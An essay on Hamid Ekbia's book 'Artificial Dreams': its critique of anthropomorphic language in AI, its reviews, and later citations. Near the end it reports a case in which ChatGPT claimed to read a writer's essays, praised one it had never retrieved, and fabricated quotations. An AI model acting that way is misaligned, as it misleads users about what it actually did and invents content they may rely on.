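# How "Artificial Dreams" by Hamid Ekbia Was Reviewed and Cited

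## What does "Artificial Dreams" argue, and how does it use its case studies?

*Artificial Dreams* (2008), by Hamid Ekbia, is a critique of artificial intelligence (AI) from the standpoint of cognitive science, the interdisciplinary study of the mind. Ekbia covers half a century of AI research by examining one or a few systems from each school and comparing what each system did with what its makers said about it. He thinks the gap between the two arises within the field, in large part from the way researchers talk about their programs.

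Ekbia trained as an engineer, then turned to cognitive science, and later to the philosophy of science and to science and technology studies (STS), which examines science and technology as social activities. In 2008 he was an associate professor at Indiana University.

Ekbia dated his preface December 2007, a year after the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth conference, where the field took its name. He wrote that AI had "failed tremendously" in some respects but had also given deep insights into minds and machines. Interest was picking up again in areas from data mining and video games to human-robot interaction and "Artificial General Intelligence", and he thought this made a reassessment necessary. The breakthroughs of deep learning were still some years off, and the neural networks in the book are small, such as a model that learns the English past tense.

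### Nine approaches and their slogans

Each of the nine chapters pairs an approach with a system or a topic. Ekbia starts with the General Problem Solver, an early program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built to imitate human problem solving. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, represents brute-force computing. Ekbia also treats that match as a scientific experiment, because it reveals influences on a result that an ordinary laboratory study tends to hide, such as metaphors and material conditions. In the chapter on cyborgs, or hybrids of organism and machine, Ekbia tries to separate the possible from the impossible in an area where science and science fiction overlap.

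Cyc, a huge store of hand-typed facts, represents the approach that puts knowledge first. Coach and Chef, which dealt with football plays and recipes, represent case-based reasoning, in which a program handles a new problem by recalling an old one. The book examines connectionism, which uses networks of simple neuron-like units, through language learning. The dynamical school describes thought with the mathematics of continuous change, and Ekbia sees in it a search for one universal tool to cover brain, body and environment together. The last two chapters discuss the humanoid robot Cog and Copycat, a program that solves letter puzzles by analogy.

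In the prologue, Ekbia describes a pattern that he finds across these schools. A new approach appears, its advocates announce that it will overthrow the earlier ones, and they put their case in one or both of two forms: intelligence is nothing but X, or intelligence has nothing to do with Y. He gives the Xs and Ys in a table, Table P.1, and they line up with the chapters like this:

| Chapter | Approach | Intelligence "is nothing but" | It "has nothing to do with" |
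|---|---|---|---|
| 1. GPS | Physical symbol system | Token manipulation | Body and environment |
| 2. Deep Blue | Supercomputing | Speed of computation | Human society |
| 3. Cyborgs | Cybernetic | Control and software | Body |
| 4. Cyc | Knowledge-intensive | Knowledge | Control structure |
| 5. Coach and Chef | Case-based | Reminiscence | Logic |
| 6. Language learning | Connectionist | Neuron-like computation | Symbols and rules |
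| 7. Mathematical models | Dynamical | Continuous state change | Discrete computation and representation |
| 8. Cog | Neorobotic | Physical interaction | Representation |
| 9. Copycat | Analogical | (no entry) | (no entry) |

According to Ekbia, none of these dichotomies holds up in practice. The revolution becomes a reform that mainstream AI absorbs, often keeping the old assumptions under new labels. He compares the newcomers to the anarchists of around 1900, who shocked Europe with assassinations and then mostly joined the traditional political camps. Meanwhile, the field has moved very far from its original aim of understanding human cognition.

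The slogans are Ekbia's own summaries, and they are starker than some of his chapters. He introduces case-based reasoning as a challenge to formal logic that gives memory a larger role and deduction a smaller one, which is a much weaker view than that intelligence has nothing to do with logic. His history of connectionism supports the pattern better. He traces the approach from David Hume's idea that the mind works by association, through theories of neural circuitry from 1943, 1949 and 1958, to the revival of 1986. That ancestry makes connectionism hard to present as a clean break.

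### Building, explaining and talking

Ekbia begins his explanation of the pattern by observing that AI researchers try to do three things at once. They build precise working systems, which is engineering. They try to explain the human mind and human behaviour, which is science. And they use psychological words, taken from the science, to describe what the engineered systems do, which he calls discursive practice. He describes these three practices of AI as "a way of doing, a way of knowing, and a way of talking".

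Engineering succeeds if it works to specification, but a scientific theory of human behaviour has to meet far more complicated criteria, because people seek truth, follow rules and pursue goals. A chess program that wins is successful engineering, yet it may not explain anything about how people play. Simon held that AI was both engineering and science, and saw no difficulty in this. Ekbia grants the appeal of "understanding by building", since a running program gives a theory of the mind a solidity that earlier psychology seemed to lack. But he thinks the engineering and the science often clash, which opens a gap between them.

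Researchers then try to bridge the gap with words, describing machines in the vocabulary of human behaviour and people as complex machines. In 1838, the computing pioneer Charles Babbage acknowledged that the likeness between mechanical and mental operations had almost forced him to use the same terms for both, and he meant to keep them because they were convenient. Ekbia accepts that analogy may be the core of human thinking, but he criticises researchers for borrowing these words without attending to how vague they are.

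An invented case shows how this can widen the gap. Suppose a program stores labelled records and retrieves the closest match, and its developer calls this "remembering". The word suggests everything that remembering involves in a person, so the program looks like a theory of memory and fewer people ask whether it is one. The developer then improves the matching a little and calls the new version "reminding" or "learning from experience", which implies a much larger advance. Ekbia makes a similar point about the field in general. He says researchers keep adding layers of anthropomorphic language, imagery and jargon, which encourages an uncritical attitude and gets in the way of the technical work.

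Ekbia argues that institutions, culture and money keep the cycle going, along with language. He also blames the mixture of disciplines, because researchers from different fields mean different things by "symbol", "representation" and even "intelligence". With so many causes, it is hard to tell whether more careful language would help much.

### The shuttle that a program "explained"

Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 chatbot ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist, and users readily credited it with understanding. The tendency to read human understanding into a program's output has since been called the Eliza effect. Ekbia thinks the effect extends well beyond chatbots, to programs that deal with a football game or a cooking session, and to a computer-generated painting or a computer-composed mazurka in the style of Chopin. He uses the term "generalized Eliza effect" for the many ways in which AI systems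 delude casual observers about their abilities.

Ekbia defines the attribution fallacy, the corresponding fault in the audience, as people's readiness to accept uncritically the implicit suggestion that a program is dealing with real-world situations. This is more specific than the familiar complaint that people see minds in machines, because the mistake is about the world the program works on. Someone could be sure that a program has no feelings or consciousness and still commit the fallacy by supposing that a program "about" cooking contains anything much like a kitchen.

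His example is a program, which he does not name, that supposedly explains why a shuttle launch failed. People who hear of such a program picture a launch pad, a crew, tanks of fuel and an explosion, and they assume the program has a roughly comparable image or model of the event. He warns that this may be extremely far from the truth. Such programs work on tiny, stripped-down worlds, and their variable names suggest a visual richness that the code lacks.

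The program might contain only four symbols, SHUTTLE, LAUNCH, COLD and FAILURE, and a rule that links any failure to an unusual condition shortly before it. Given the right input, it would print that the launch failed because of the cold. In the program, only the name would distinguish a shuttle from a car that won't start in cold weather.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott had proposed a remedy for this in 1976. McDermott complained that researchers beg the question when they call the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". The short article *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces McDermott's advice to call the loop "G0034" instead and see whether anyone still believes that it understands anything. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, describes the error as naming parts of a program after what one would like it to do. Under McDermott's rule, the shuttle program would output that G0037 occurred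 because of G0036, which few people would call an explanation.

The shuttle story is limited evidence because it shows how a reader could go wrong, but not how thin any actual program was. The case studies have to establish that, and Ekbia sometimes picks old or minor systems because the effect is easiest to see there.

Ekbia lays most of the blame on researchers and authors who do nothing to stop the effect. He says few of them warn readers that "entities in models appear to be much more complex than they really are". Some have too much invested in their projects and, being human, half believe the suggestion themselves. They are also under pressure to deliver science and engineering together.

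### How he judges a project

Ekbia judges a system by how its researchers respond to bugs and glitches, not by the bugs themselves, because all technical work has them. He looks at whether the researchers go back to the assumptions that caused the trouble or look for a quick fix, and whether they begin with small, well-understood domains or leap from a raw intuition to a complicated system. For him, a project's importance depends on how well what it does and signifies matches what its makers claim. Size and sophistication matter much less, so a system with trivial-looking ambitions may be more promising than a grand project "with hidden disparities between word and deed".

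This gives Ekbia a wider notion of AI hype than the usual one. It includes broken promises and wild predictions, but also psychological descriptions that make a program seem closer to the mind than it is, even if nobody has predicted anything.

Cyc is the plainest case for the test. Ekbia opens that chapter with its creators' plan for the $50 million project, which began in 1984. For the first ten years, people were to enter facts by hand, about a million of them on the early estimates, taking two person-centuries of labour. By the late 1990s the machine was to acquire knowledge by reading, until it had gone "beyond the frontiers of human knowledge", and then run its own research projects. In 1997 Doug Lenat, the main figure behind Cyc, wrote that "we planned to have it learning on its own" by 2001. No such machine existed when Ekbia's book came out.

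For Cog, the mismatch lies in its designers' description of the robot as embodied, embedded, developing and integrated. Ekbia repeats these adjectives but qualifies them, saying that the body is some fraction of a human one and that the robot is "socialized" only in a very minor way. A few lines later he quotes Rodney Brooks, who led the project, predicting that the distinction between people and robots will disappear.

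Copycat's world is far smaller. Told that "abc" changes to "abd", it has to say what "iijjkk" should change to, and its answers include "iijjll" and "iijjdd". Ekbia mentions creativity in connection with Copycat, but only "a minute one". A small claim about such a small world is almost bound to do well on his test. This matters because Copycat's originator, Douglas Hofstadter, was Ekbia's mentor.

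### A critic from inside

Ekbia calls his approach technical-critical practice, by which he means criticism that deals with a system's technical workings as well as its concepts and social setting. He takes it from Philip Agre, an AI researcher who became a critic of the field and whose 1997 essay "Toward a Critical Technical Practice" is in Ekbia's bibliography. Ekbia borrows many ideas from STS, but his approach responds to a weakness he sees in it. He finds its practitioners too far from the formal and technical issues at the heart of AI, and scientists tend to take their analyses as attacks. His book includes appendices on the search method behind chess programs and on how neural networks learn. In the epilogue, Ekbia observes that scientists seldom examine their own background assumptions and leave that job to outsiders, and he says he wants "to contribute, rather than refute".

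Ekbia names many earlier critics of AI. McDermott and Agre criticised it from within, and the outside critics include the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman. Dreyfus held that human experience consists of skills for getting around in the world, which an isolated mind manipulating symbols could not capture. Ekbia reports that many AI researchers came to agree. But the AI community mostly disregarded social critics. Ekbia classes his own work as "reflexive", a third kind of critique beside the philosophical and the social.

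The word "dreams" in the title also reflects Ekbia's constructive aim. By "dream" he means something that "motivates inquiry, drives action, and invites commitment", and he says he does not mean an illusion or mere fantasy. Every chapter has a dream in its subtitle, and most of these dreams belong to thinkers from outside AI, such as Hobbes's numerical dream in the chapter on Deep Blue, Boole's logical dream in the one on Cyc, and La Mettrie's mechanical dream in the one on Cog. Ekbia traces AI as a whole to an old human wish to create things in our own image, and he leaves open whether AI will succeed.

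The publisher's description at the front of the book is harsher, giving the goal as separating the dreams that people have realised, or could realise, from those that are "constructed through discourse and are unrealizable". The two accounts are compatible up to a point, since an impossible goal can still motivate good research. But the description implies that the book will judge which dreams are impossible, whereas Ekbia says in the prologue that he does not aim to advocate certain approaches while debunking others. Someone who had read only the description would expect a more dismissive book.

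## What did reviewers praise and criticise?

The two known reviews of *Artificial Dreams*, one for librarians and one for psychologists, both recommended the book. Cambridge University Press quotes them on its page for the book. The quoted passages contain only praise, but the publisher chose them, so the full reviews may also include criticism.

### Tappert and Palij

C. Tappert of Pace University reviewed the book for CHOICE, which advises libraries on what to buy. The publisher gives no date for the review. Tappert found the book "interesting, entertaining" and rated it "Highly Recommended". Tappert considered a major contribution of the book to be its taxonomy and historical review of the different views of AI, which it covers in individual chapters.

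On this account, the book is mainly useful as a survey of the field. Ekbia uses the survey to support an argument about the gap between what programs do and what researchers say about them. A student could learn from the book what case-based reasoning is and still reject that argument. It is also possible to accept the argument but dislike the taxonomy, perhaps because "supercomputing" seems more like a kind of hardware than a view of intelligence.

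Tappert also wrote that the book is about how some AI dreams "become valued contributions" while others become only unrealizable projects. Tappert probably borrowed this sentence from the publisher's description, which has almost the same wording, so it is poor evidence that an independent reader thought Ekbia had told the two kinds of dream apart. The remark about the taxonomy has no parallel in that description, so it is a better guide to what Tappert valued.

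Michael Palij's review, "Do AI researchers dream of electric sheep?", appeared on 11 March 2009 in PsycCRITIQUES, a review journal for psychologists. The title plays on Philip K. Dick's novel about androids. The opening of the abstract, reproduced in *Artificial Dreams & Artificial Intelligence*, a list of publications on Meta-Guide.com, describes the book as part history, part critical analysis of AI research programmes and their theoretical assumptions, and part "cautionary tale". This description is closer to Ekbia's purpose than Tappert's summary because it gives criticism and warning as much weight as history.

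In the passages the publisher quotes, Palij praised the "clear and accessible style", the breadth of coverage and the extensive references. He expected lay readers and researchers outside AI to enjoy the book. He also thought it would interest cognitive psychologists who cared about AI but had not kept up with it.

The contents of Ekbia's book help explain that recommendation. The longest chapter, at 47 pages, covers connectionism and language learning, and an appendix covers the debate about language acquisition. The bibliography is about twenty pages long and includes papers on robotics and neural network models as well as works by Michel Foucault and John Dewey.

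All the readers Palij mentions in these passages are outside AI. They have the most to gain from a readable survey but are the least likely to notice if Ekbia has described a program unfairly. A book can also be clear, broad and well referenced even if its main argument is wrong. The publisher's ellipses show cuts before, between and after the quoted sentences, so Palij may have dealt with the argument elsewhere in the review.

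### Two stray quotations and some missing reviewers

The publisher's page quotes four reviews, but two of them concern a different book, evidently a physics textbook. Krsna Dev of Middlebury College predicts that within a year "all undergraduate physics majors will own a copy of this book", and J. R. Buriaga of Whitman College praises the "informal and inviting" writing of an author named Morin. Buriaga's comment is easier to miscount because, like one of the genuine reviews, it comes from CHOICE.

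General web searches turn up no reviews in journals of AI, information science, philosophy or STS, but some may exist, because such searches easily miss short reviews in specialist journals. The evidence is a little firmer for *Technology and Culture*, a journal on the history of technology. *A Complete Bibliography of Publications in Technology and Culture* (Beebe, 2023) indexes the title words of everything the journal published from 2000 to 2009. The journal lists each review under the title of the book reviewed, and the only titles containing "Artificial" date from 2000 and 2004, before this book was published. The index would not include a review from 2010 or later.

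Specialist reviewers could have checked claims that a librarian or a psychologist might let pass. People who had built case-based programs could have judged whether Ekbia describes Coach and Chef fairly, and STS scholars could have answered his complaint that they stay too far from the technical issues.

Philosophers might have disputed the way Ekbia sorts them by their attitude to AI. His scale runs from "total embrace", where he puts Margaret Boden and Daniel Dennett, to "totally dismissive", where he puts John Searle. It is odd to list Boden and Dennett among AI's critics if they embrace it totally. Searle objects that AI systems lack intentionality, which Ekbia explains as meaning that they are unconscious and manipulate meaningless signs.

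In the preface, Ekbia thanks Thomas Roth-Berghofer, a researcher in case-based reasoning, and two anonymous reviewers for reading the manuscript closely. Their comments may have improved the book, but they don't replace a published review that other people can examine.

### Weak programs as evidence

The publisher's quotations from Tappert and Palij don't discuss Ekbia's case-study method. The method is open to at least two objections, one about his choice of systems and one about his independence, but the quotations give no basis for attributing either to the reviewers.

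Ekbia anticipates the first criticism, admitting that he sometimes chose systems that might seem "old, minor, or insignificant", even to the people who made them. He replies that such systems show the Eliza effect at full strength. Because they are "inferior" examples of AI, they illustrate human susceptibility to the effect in ways that superior examples cannot. He counts this among the major "indirect" lessons of AI for cognitive science, those that come from studying how the field developed.

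This is a good reply as an argument about people. A weak program works like a sugar pill in a drug trial. If patients report that the pill helped them, the drug cannot be the reason, because the pill contains none. Likewise, if readers credit a crude recipe program with understanding food, they must have got the idea from something other than the program's abilities, such as its vocabulary or its authors' descriptions. With an impressive program, it would be much harder to separate the illusion from deserved credit.

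Even so, a weak program only gives people an opportunity to be fooled, and a close reading of it can't show whether or how often they are. One could test this by giving half of a group an article about Chef in its original wording, and the other half the same article with meaningless codes in place of the cooking terms. If the first half credited the program with far more knowledge, that would be direct evidence for the attribution fallacy and give some idea of its size.

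The reply does much less to support a verdict on AI as a whole. Ekbia also wants to criticise whole approaches for the gap between what people claim about systems and what the systems do. Choosing systems because that gap is easy to see weakens the criticism, since a researcher could fairly answer that Ekbia went looking for programs with inflated descriptions and found some.

This objection matters more for some chapters than others. Coach and Chef, both described in 1989 publications, look like the kind of system he has in mind. Deep Blue and Cyc do not, and Cyc was large, famous and expensive. GPS is old, but it belongs in a history because it was central to the field in its day. The objection is therefore strongest against the chapter on case-based reasoning, which at 38 pages is longer than the one on Deep Blue.

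Cyc's missed schedule is strong evidence against the plan for Cyc, but weaker evidence against the general idea of giving programs a lot of knowledge, because other projects used that idea more narrowly. One was Dendral, a 1960s program that proposed explanatory hypotheses in organic chemistry. Ekbia's bibliography includes a paper on it. Cyc is prominent but may not be representative, so judging the whole approach would require comparing it with programs like Dendral.

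Ekbia sympathetically cites the historian of science Mario Biagioli's observation that some scientists "read local critiques as general ones". But AI researchers would have some reason to read Ekbia's case studies as an attack on the field, because he also draws general conclusions, most importantly that AI's revolutions end as reforms.

The selection objection weakens that historical claim only a little, because the claim depends on what each school announced and what became of it afterwards. Even a minor program can be enough to introduce that story. Ekbia's further claim that AI's revolutions are unusual is harder to support in this way. He concedes that other sciences also develop in bursts, but says that in AI they take an "unusually 'revolutionary' character". Nine chapters on AI can document the slogans, but to show that they are unusual he would need a comparison with another young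 field, such as early genetics or psychoanalysis.

One defence of Ekbia's method is that comparing a program's inner workings with the language used to describe it takes a lot of work, and nobody could do that for hundreds of systems. A broad survey would have to rely on the researchers' own descriptions, which Ekbia distrusts. But because he chose depth over breadth, his conclusions about individual programs are better supported than his conclusions about the field.

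### The mentor's program

The second objection concerns Copycat, which came from Douglas Hofstadter's research group. Ekbia belonged to the group and did his doctorate under Hofstadter. He is open about the connection. He dedicated the book "To Doug and Mahin" (Mahin is his wife) and thanks Hofstadter "first and foremost" in the preface.

Ekbia credits Hofstadter with instilling "the original dream" through his writings, teaching him to be sceptical of unfounded claims, and insisting on simple and accessible prose, the quality Palij singled out. Hofstadter's influence began before they worked together. In the 1980s, when Ekbia was in distress and desperate for exciting ideas, a friend gave him Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. So Hofstadter influenced the standards that Ekbia uses to judge AI systems, including one of Hofstadter's own.

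Those standards, which favour small domains, happen to suit Copycat and its letter puzzles. Ekbia also wants projects to stay committed to their principles as they develop, whether these concern design, performance or psychological realism. Psychological realism fits Copycat, which was built to model how people make analogies. Ekbia has a good reason to prefer small domains, since it is easier to see what a small program is really doing. But a critic from another tradition might have started with different standards, and one who cared mostly about what a system can accomplish would rank Deep Blue far above Copycat.

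Ekbia's table of slogans has a similar problem, because analogical AI is the only one of the nine approaches without an entry. The innocent explanation is that Hofstadter's group never announced a revolution, and the table is meant to give only "salient examples". Yet Ekbia himself cites Hofstadter for the idea that analogies may be the core of human cognition. That idea could be turned into the slogan "intelligence is nothing but analogy" with no more exaggeration than in the entry for case-based reasoning.

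By choosing Copycat to represent research on analogy, Ekbia also touched on a dispute involving Hofstadter. The main alternative was the structure-mapping engine, a program by Brian Falkenhainer, Kenneth Forbus and Dedre Gentner that looks for a matching pattern of relations between two descriptions. In a 1992 paper, Hofstadter, David Chalmers and Robert French objected that people had prepared the descriptions in advance, which left out the hardest part of making an analogy. Forbus, Gentner and their colleagues replied in 1998, defending a method of matching that works across domains. Ekbia's bibliography includes both papers, so he knew of the dispute. An author from the other camp might well have built the chapter around the structure-mapping engine and presented Copycat as the rival.

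The chapter's illustrations also lean towards Hofstadter's group. Of the seven figures Ekbia lists for it, the first three show work by Aaron, Harold Cohen's painting program. Two of the others illustrate Copycat and one its successor, James Marshall's Metacat. Ekbia thanks Marshall, a member of the group, in the preface for occasional discussions.

Ekbia's stated neutrality and his modest claims for Copycat count in his favour. So does the chapter's brevity, since it has 23 pages and only the one on GPS is shorter. He also had ties to two schools that he nonetheless treats critically, giving each a slogan in his table. In the preface he thanks David Leake, a specialist in case-based reasoning, for starting him on the path to becoming "a 'real' AI person". He also thanks Robert Port, Linda Smith and Esther Thelen, all prominent in the dynamical school.

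The tie with Hofstadter was closer than any of these, so it is reasonable to be wary when Ekbia ranks Copycat above other systems. This concern applies much less to his criticism of Cyc, because Cyc's own creators set the schedule it failed to meet, and anyone can check it.

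## How often is the book cited in later critiques of AI hype, and for what?

In April 2026, the publisher's page for Ekbia's book showed 46 works citing it, about 2.6 a year since 2008. Critics of AI still make the book's main argument, that describing programs in psychological terms leads people to expect too much of them. But several recent papers credit related ideas to Joseph Weizenbaum, Douglas Hofstadter or Drew McDermott, who all published on the subject before Ekbia.

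### What the count covers

A citation count depends on which documents an index covers and how well it matches their references. Cambridge takes its counts from Crossref, a registry where publishers deposit the reference lists of their books and articles, so the counts miss citations in works whose publishers deposit none. Google Scholar searches the web more widely, including theses and preprints, and usually finds more citations. Commercial databases such as Web of Science include only selected journals and tend to cover books less well.

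An index can also fail to match two references to the same book. Cambridge dates the print edition 2008 but the online edition June 2012, so authors may cite the same text under different years. The subtitle can vary too, and it appears with "NonBiological" as one word in the publisher's quotation from Michael Palij's review. For these reasons, 46 is probably an undercount.

The fairest way to judge whether 46 is a low number would be to compare it with the totals for similar books in the same index, such as Philip Agre's *Computation and Human Experience* (1997) and Lucy Suchman's *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007), both also from Cambridge. The same total could come from a burst of interest around 2010 or from a revival after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the revival would be much more significant for a book about exaggerated claims.

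The total also doesn't show why people cited the book. A specialist in any of the approaches it covers could cite one chapter without being interested in hype. Others may cite the book for its taxonomy, which C. Tappert's review singled out.

The total should exclude any citations by Ekbia himself. He has published steadily since 2008, and a survey such as his "Fifty Years of Research in Artificial Intelligence" (2010) would be a natural place to mention the book. Five self-citations would be more than a tenth of the 46. He and Bonnie Nardi later developed the idea of heteromation, the extraction of economic value from cheap or unpaid human labour through computer networks. People who want that idea will probably cite their 2017 book, so his later work may not have drawn many citations to *Artificial Dreams*.

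### Four papers that leave him out

Four papers from 2024 to 2026 cover subjects close to Ekbia's, but none cites any of his work.

The omission of Ekbia's book is most surprising in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (Rehak, 2025), which criticises popular stories about AI, such as the claim that AI systems make decisions or process knowledge. Rehak names earlier scholars the paper builds on, including Alan Turing, Hubert Dreyfus and Weizenbaum, and goes straight from Weizenbaum's 1976 book to Vincent Mosco's from 2005. The references also include a 1989 German critique of expert systems, so Rehak was willing to use criticism that was older than Ekbia's and aimed at equally dated technology.

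*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the habit of crediting non-human things with human qualities, cites Weizenbaum for the Eliza effect. Its 198 references also include McDermott's 1976 article. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) credits Hofstadter instead, and describes the effect as people's habit of crediting conversational programs with "much more complicated processes and abilities" than the programs deserve. Ekbia made a very similar complaint about what programs represent.

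In *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, the psychologist Lin (2024) lists six fallacies behind the proposal to replace human research participants with language models. One is an "anthropomorphism fallacy". Another, closer to Ekbia's argument, is treating a match between a model's answers and people's answers as an explanation of how people think. Lin objects that two systems can give correlated answers without sharing a mechanism. Ekbia described the same gap between engineering and science, but Lin does not cite him.

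Four papers are a small sample. If one in ten papers of this kind cited Ekbia, four picked at random would all omit him about two times in three. If half cited him, that would happen only one time in sixteen. The book is therefore probably not a standard reference in this literature, though it could be cited occasionally. The result is also weak evidence about popular books on the subject, such as Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI Snake Oil* (2024), and Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's *The AI Con* (2025).

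### Why others get the credit

Hofstadter had already said much of what Ekbia says about the Eliza effect. Dillon's gender critique of the term, *The Eliza Effect and Its Dangers*, quotes Hofstadter's 1995 definition of it as people's susceptibility to read "far more understanding than is warranted" into strings of symbols produced by computers. Hofstadter also listed the conclusions that readers draw from enthusiastic reports about programs, including that "computers understand the physical world", which is close to the attribution fallacy. He blamed a mentality, both inside and outside the field, that accepts anthropomorphic descriptions too easily.

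Someone who needs a single reference for the broad effect therefore has good reason to cite Hofstadter. Ekbia added mostly detail, through case studies and an account of the pressures on researchers.

Later critiques usually trace the argument about misleading vocabulary to McDermott. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) devotes one of its four fallacies to his "wishful mnemonics". Melanie Mitchell starts from McDermott even though she comes from the same research group as Ekbia, having developed Copycat with Hofstadter. She thanks Hofstadter in the acknowledgments and cites his essay "Waking Up from the Boolean Dream", whose title resembles the "logical dream" of Boole in Ekbia's chapter on Cyc.

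Mitchell's examples come from companies as well as laboratories. An IBM executive said that Watson could "read" the world's entire health-care literature within seconds, and IBM said on its website that the system understood context and nuance in seven languages. Mitchell argues that even if such words are meant only as shorthand, they can mislead the public and journalists, and can unconsciously shape how experts think about their own systems. According to a summary of her talk in the workshop report *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), she sees analogy as central to intelligence but thinks that careless analogies lead people to "over attribute" abilities to AI. Ekbia also defends analogy while criticising how researchers use it.

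Recent writers on hype put more weight on money and power. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) takes its definition of hype, the "misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance", from the philosopher Adriana Placani. It argues that anthropomorphic language helps produce the misperceptions that hype depends on. Ekbia made almost the same causal claim, but he was mostly concerned with the damage to research.

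Some critics also object to the field's name. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, denies that the term refers to a coherent set of technologies, and Rehak uses "Zeitgeist AI" for applying it to almost anything digital. In *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, an extract from their book, Bender and Hanna report that John McCarthy wanted the Dartmouth workshop's name to help him exclude Norbert Wiener, the pioneer of cybernetics. In 2008 Ekbia was less interested in the label and counted cybernetics among his nine approaches to AI. He has since moved closer to these critics and complains that "AI" has become an umbrella term for technologies that companies sell to the public as snake oil.

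Dillon's essay criticizes Hofstadter on grounds that would also apply to Ekbia, who shares Hofstadter's preference for small domains. Hofstadter called the distortion inadvertent but admitted that researchers benefit from ambiguous descriptions. He excused his own group because its domains were so "stripped-down" that its claims could not be very grandiose. Dillon replies that researchers use the Eliza effect deliberately, and that exposing other people's hype is a way of promoting one's own approach.

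Dillon's point about motive is only partly convincing. Researchers can benefit from an ambiguity they didn't plan, and Ekbia's explanation, that they half believe the suggestion themselves, accounts for many of the same facts. A rival's criticism may still be correct, but Dillon gives a good reason to apply Ekbia's test to Copycat as strictly as to Cyc.

### The attribution fallacy in retelling

Wikipedia's article *ELIZA effect* cites the book. Its notes list Ekbia straight after a 1999 paper by Tom Fenton-Kerr, whom they quote as saying that the effect appears in "almost all modes of human/computer interaction". This suggests that the article cites Ekbia for a broad version of the effect that goes beyond text. If so, the notes support Ekbia's generalisation but also show that Fenton-Kerr had made a similar one nine years earlier.

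The meaning of "attribution fallacy" has changed more. Ekbia uses the term for uncritically accepting a suggestion that a program is dealing with real-world situations. A later summary of his career describes it as a human tendency to attribute too much intelligence to artifacts, much as people anthropomorphise their pets and toys.

Each version covers cases that the other misses. Someone who thinks a robot vacuum cleaner is clever over-attributes intelligence, but is right that it deals with a real floor. Someone who thinks a program about a shuttle launch is stupid, but still assumes it contains a detailed model of the shuttle, commits the fallacy Ekbia described but not the one in the summary. The summary also omits the researchers, whose suggestive descriptions are part of the original idea. The summary's version is hard to distinguish from the ordinary Eliza effect, so there is little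 reason to cite Ekbia for it.

The stricter version would still be useful. Freire and colleagues define ten related terms, from animism to "linguistic pareidolia" (seeing a mind behind human-like language), but none refers to a mistake about the situation a program is dealing with.

Stone and Stojnić discuss a 2025 case of such a mistake, in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. When she asked how it would know which were strongest, the reply was that it would read them "the same way an editor or agent would". She sent a link, and ChatGPT generated praise for "a stunning piece" without having retrieved the text. Later it produced fake quotations from her work.

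Stone and Stojnić present this as an Eliza effect because the replies encouraged Guinzburg to misunderstand how the system worked. It is also a clear example of Ekbia's fallacy. A user could be certain that ChatGPT had no mind or literary taste and still assume that it had the text of the essay.

The case differs from Ekbia's examples, such as the shuttle story, because the misleading words came from the program's own output rather than from people naming its symbols and describing what it did. McDermott's remedy of replacing suggestive names in the code with meaningless ones would not have helped Guinzburg, who never saw any code.

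Explaining how a system works may not help much either. Freire and colleagues describe a study in which students spent a week in workshops programming Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Afterwards they considered it more intelligent and felt closer to it, and their ratings of how human it seemed did not fall significantly. This complicates Ekbia's argument, which blames researchers for failing to warn their readers. But the study measured impressions of intelligence and closeness, which fit the looser version of the fallacy. The students may well have learned what information Alexa was using.

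Few of the studies in Freire and colleagues' review deliberately varied how human-like a description was, so it is still hard to say how much difference the wording makes.

### Does the charge fit AI in 2026?

The misleading names in AI are now often the names of tests. Mitchell points out that researchers name benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing systems, after the skills they hope to measure, such as "reading comprehension". When machines beat the human scores on some benchmarks in the years before 2021, headlines announced that computers were getting better than people at reading. She replied that the tests covered only narrow versions of the skills, and that machines could succeed on many of them by exploiting statistical shortcuts. Ekbia's way of judging a project extends easily to test names, because a test's name is also a claim about what a high score means.

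The general charge that AI programs only appear to deal with real-world situations no longer holds. Stone and Stojnić cite the journalist Ezra Klein, who in 2025 needed a camp for his children on two odd days and asked GPT-5, an OpenAI model, for help. It listed almost a dozen real camps, and he enrolled the children in one. Klein was not committing the attribution fallacy when he concluded that the program had helped with a real problem. Freire and colleagues likewise accept that some systems can pursue goals with a degree of autonomy, and they suggest the name "agentic tool" because it does not imply human intentions. Comparing each claim with the program's performance is still worthwhile. Klein also wrote that GPT-5 was the first AI system that felt like an actual assistant, but a good list of camps is evidence for only a small part of what an assistant does.
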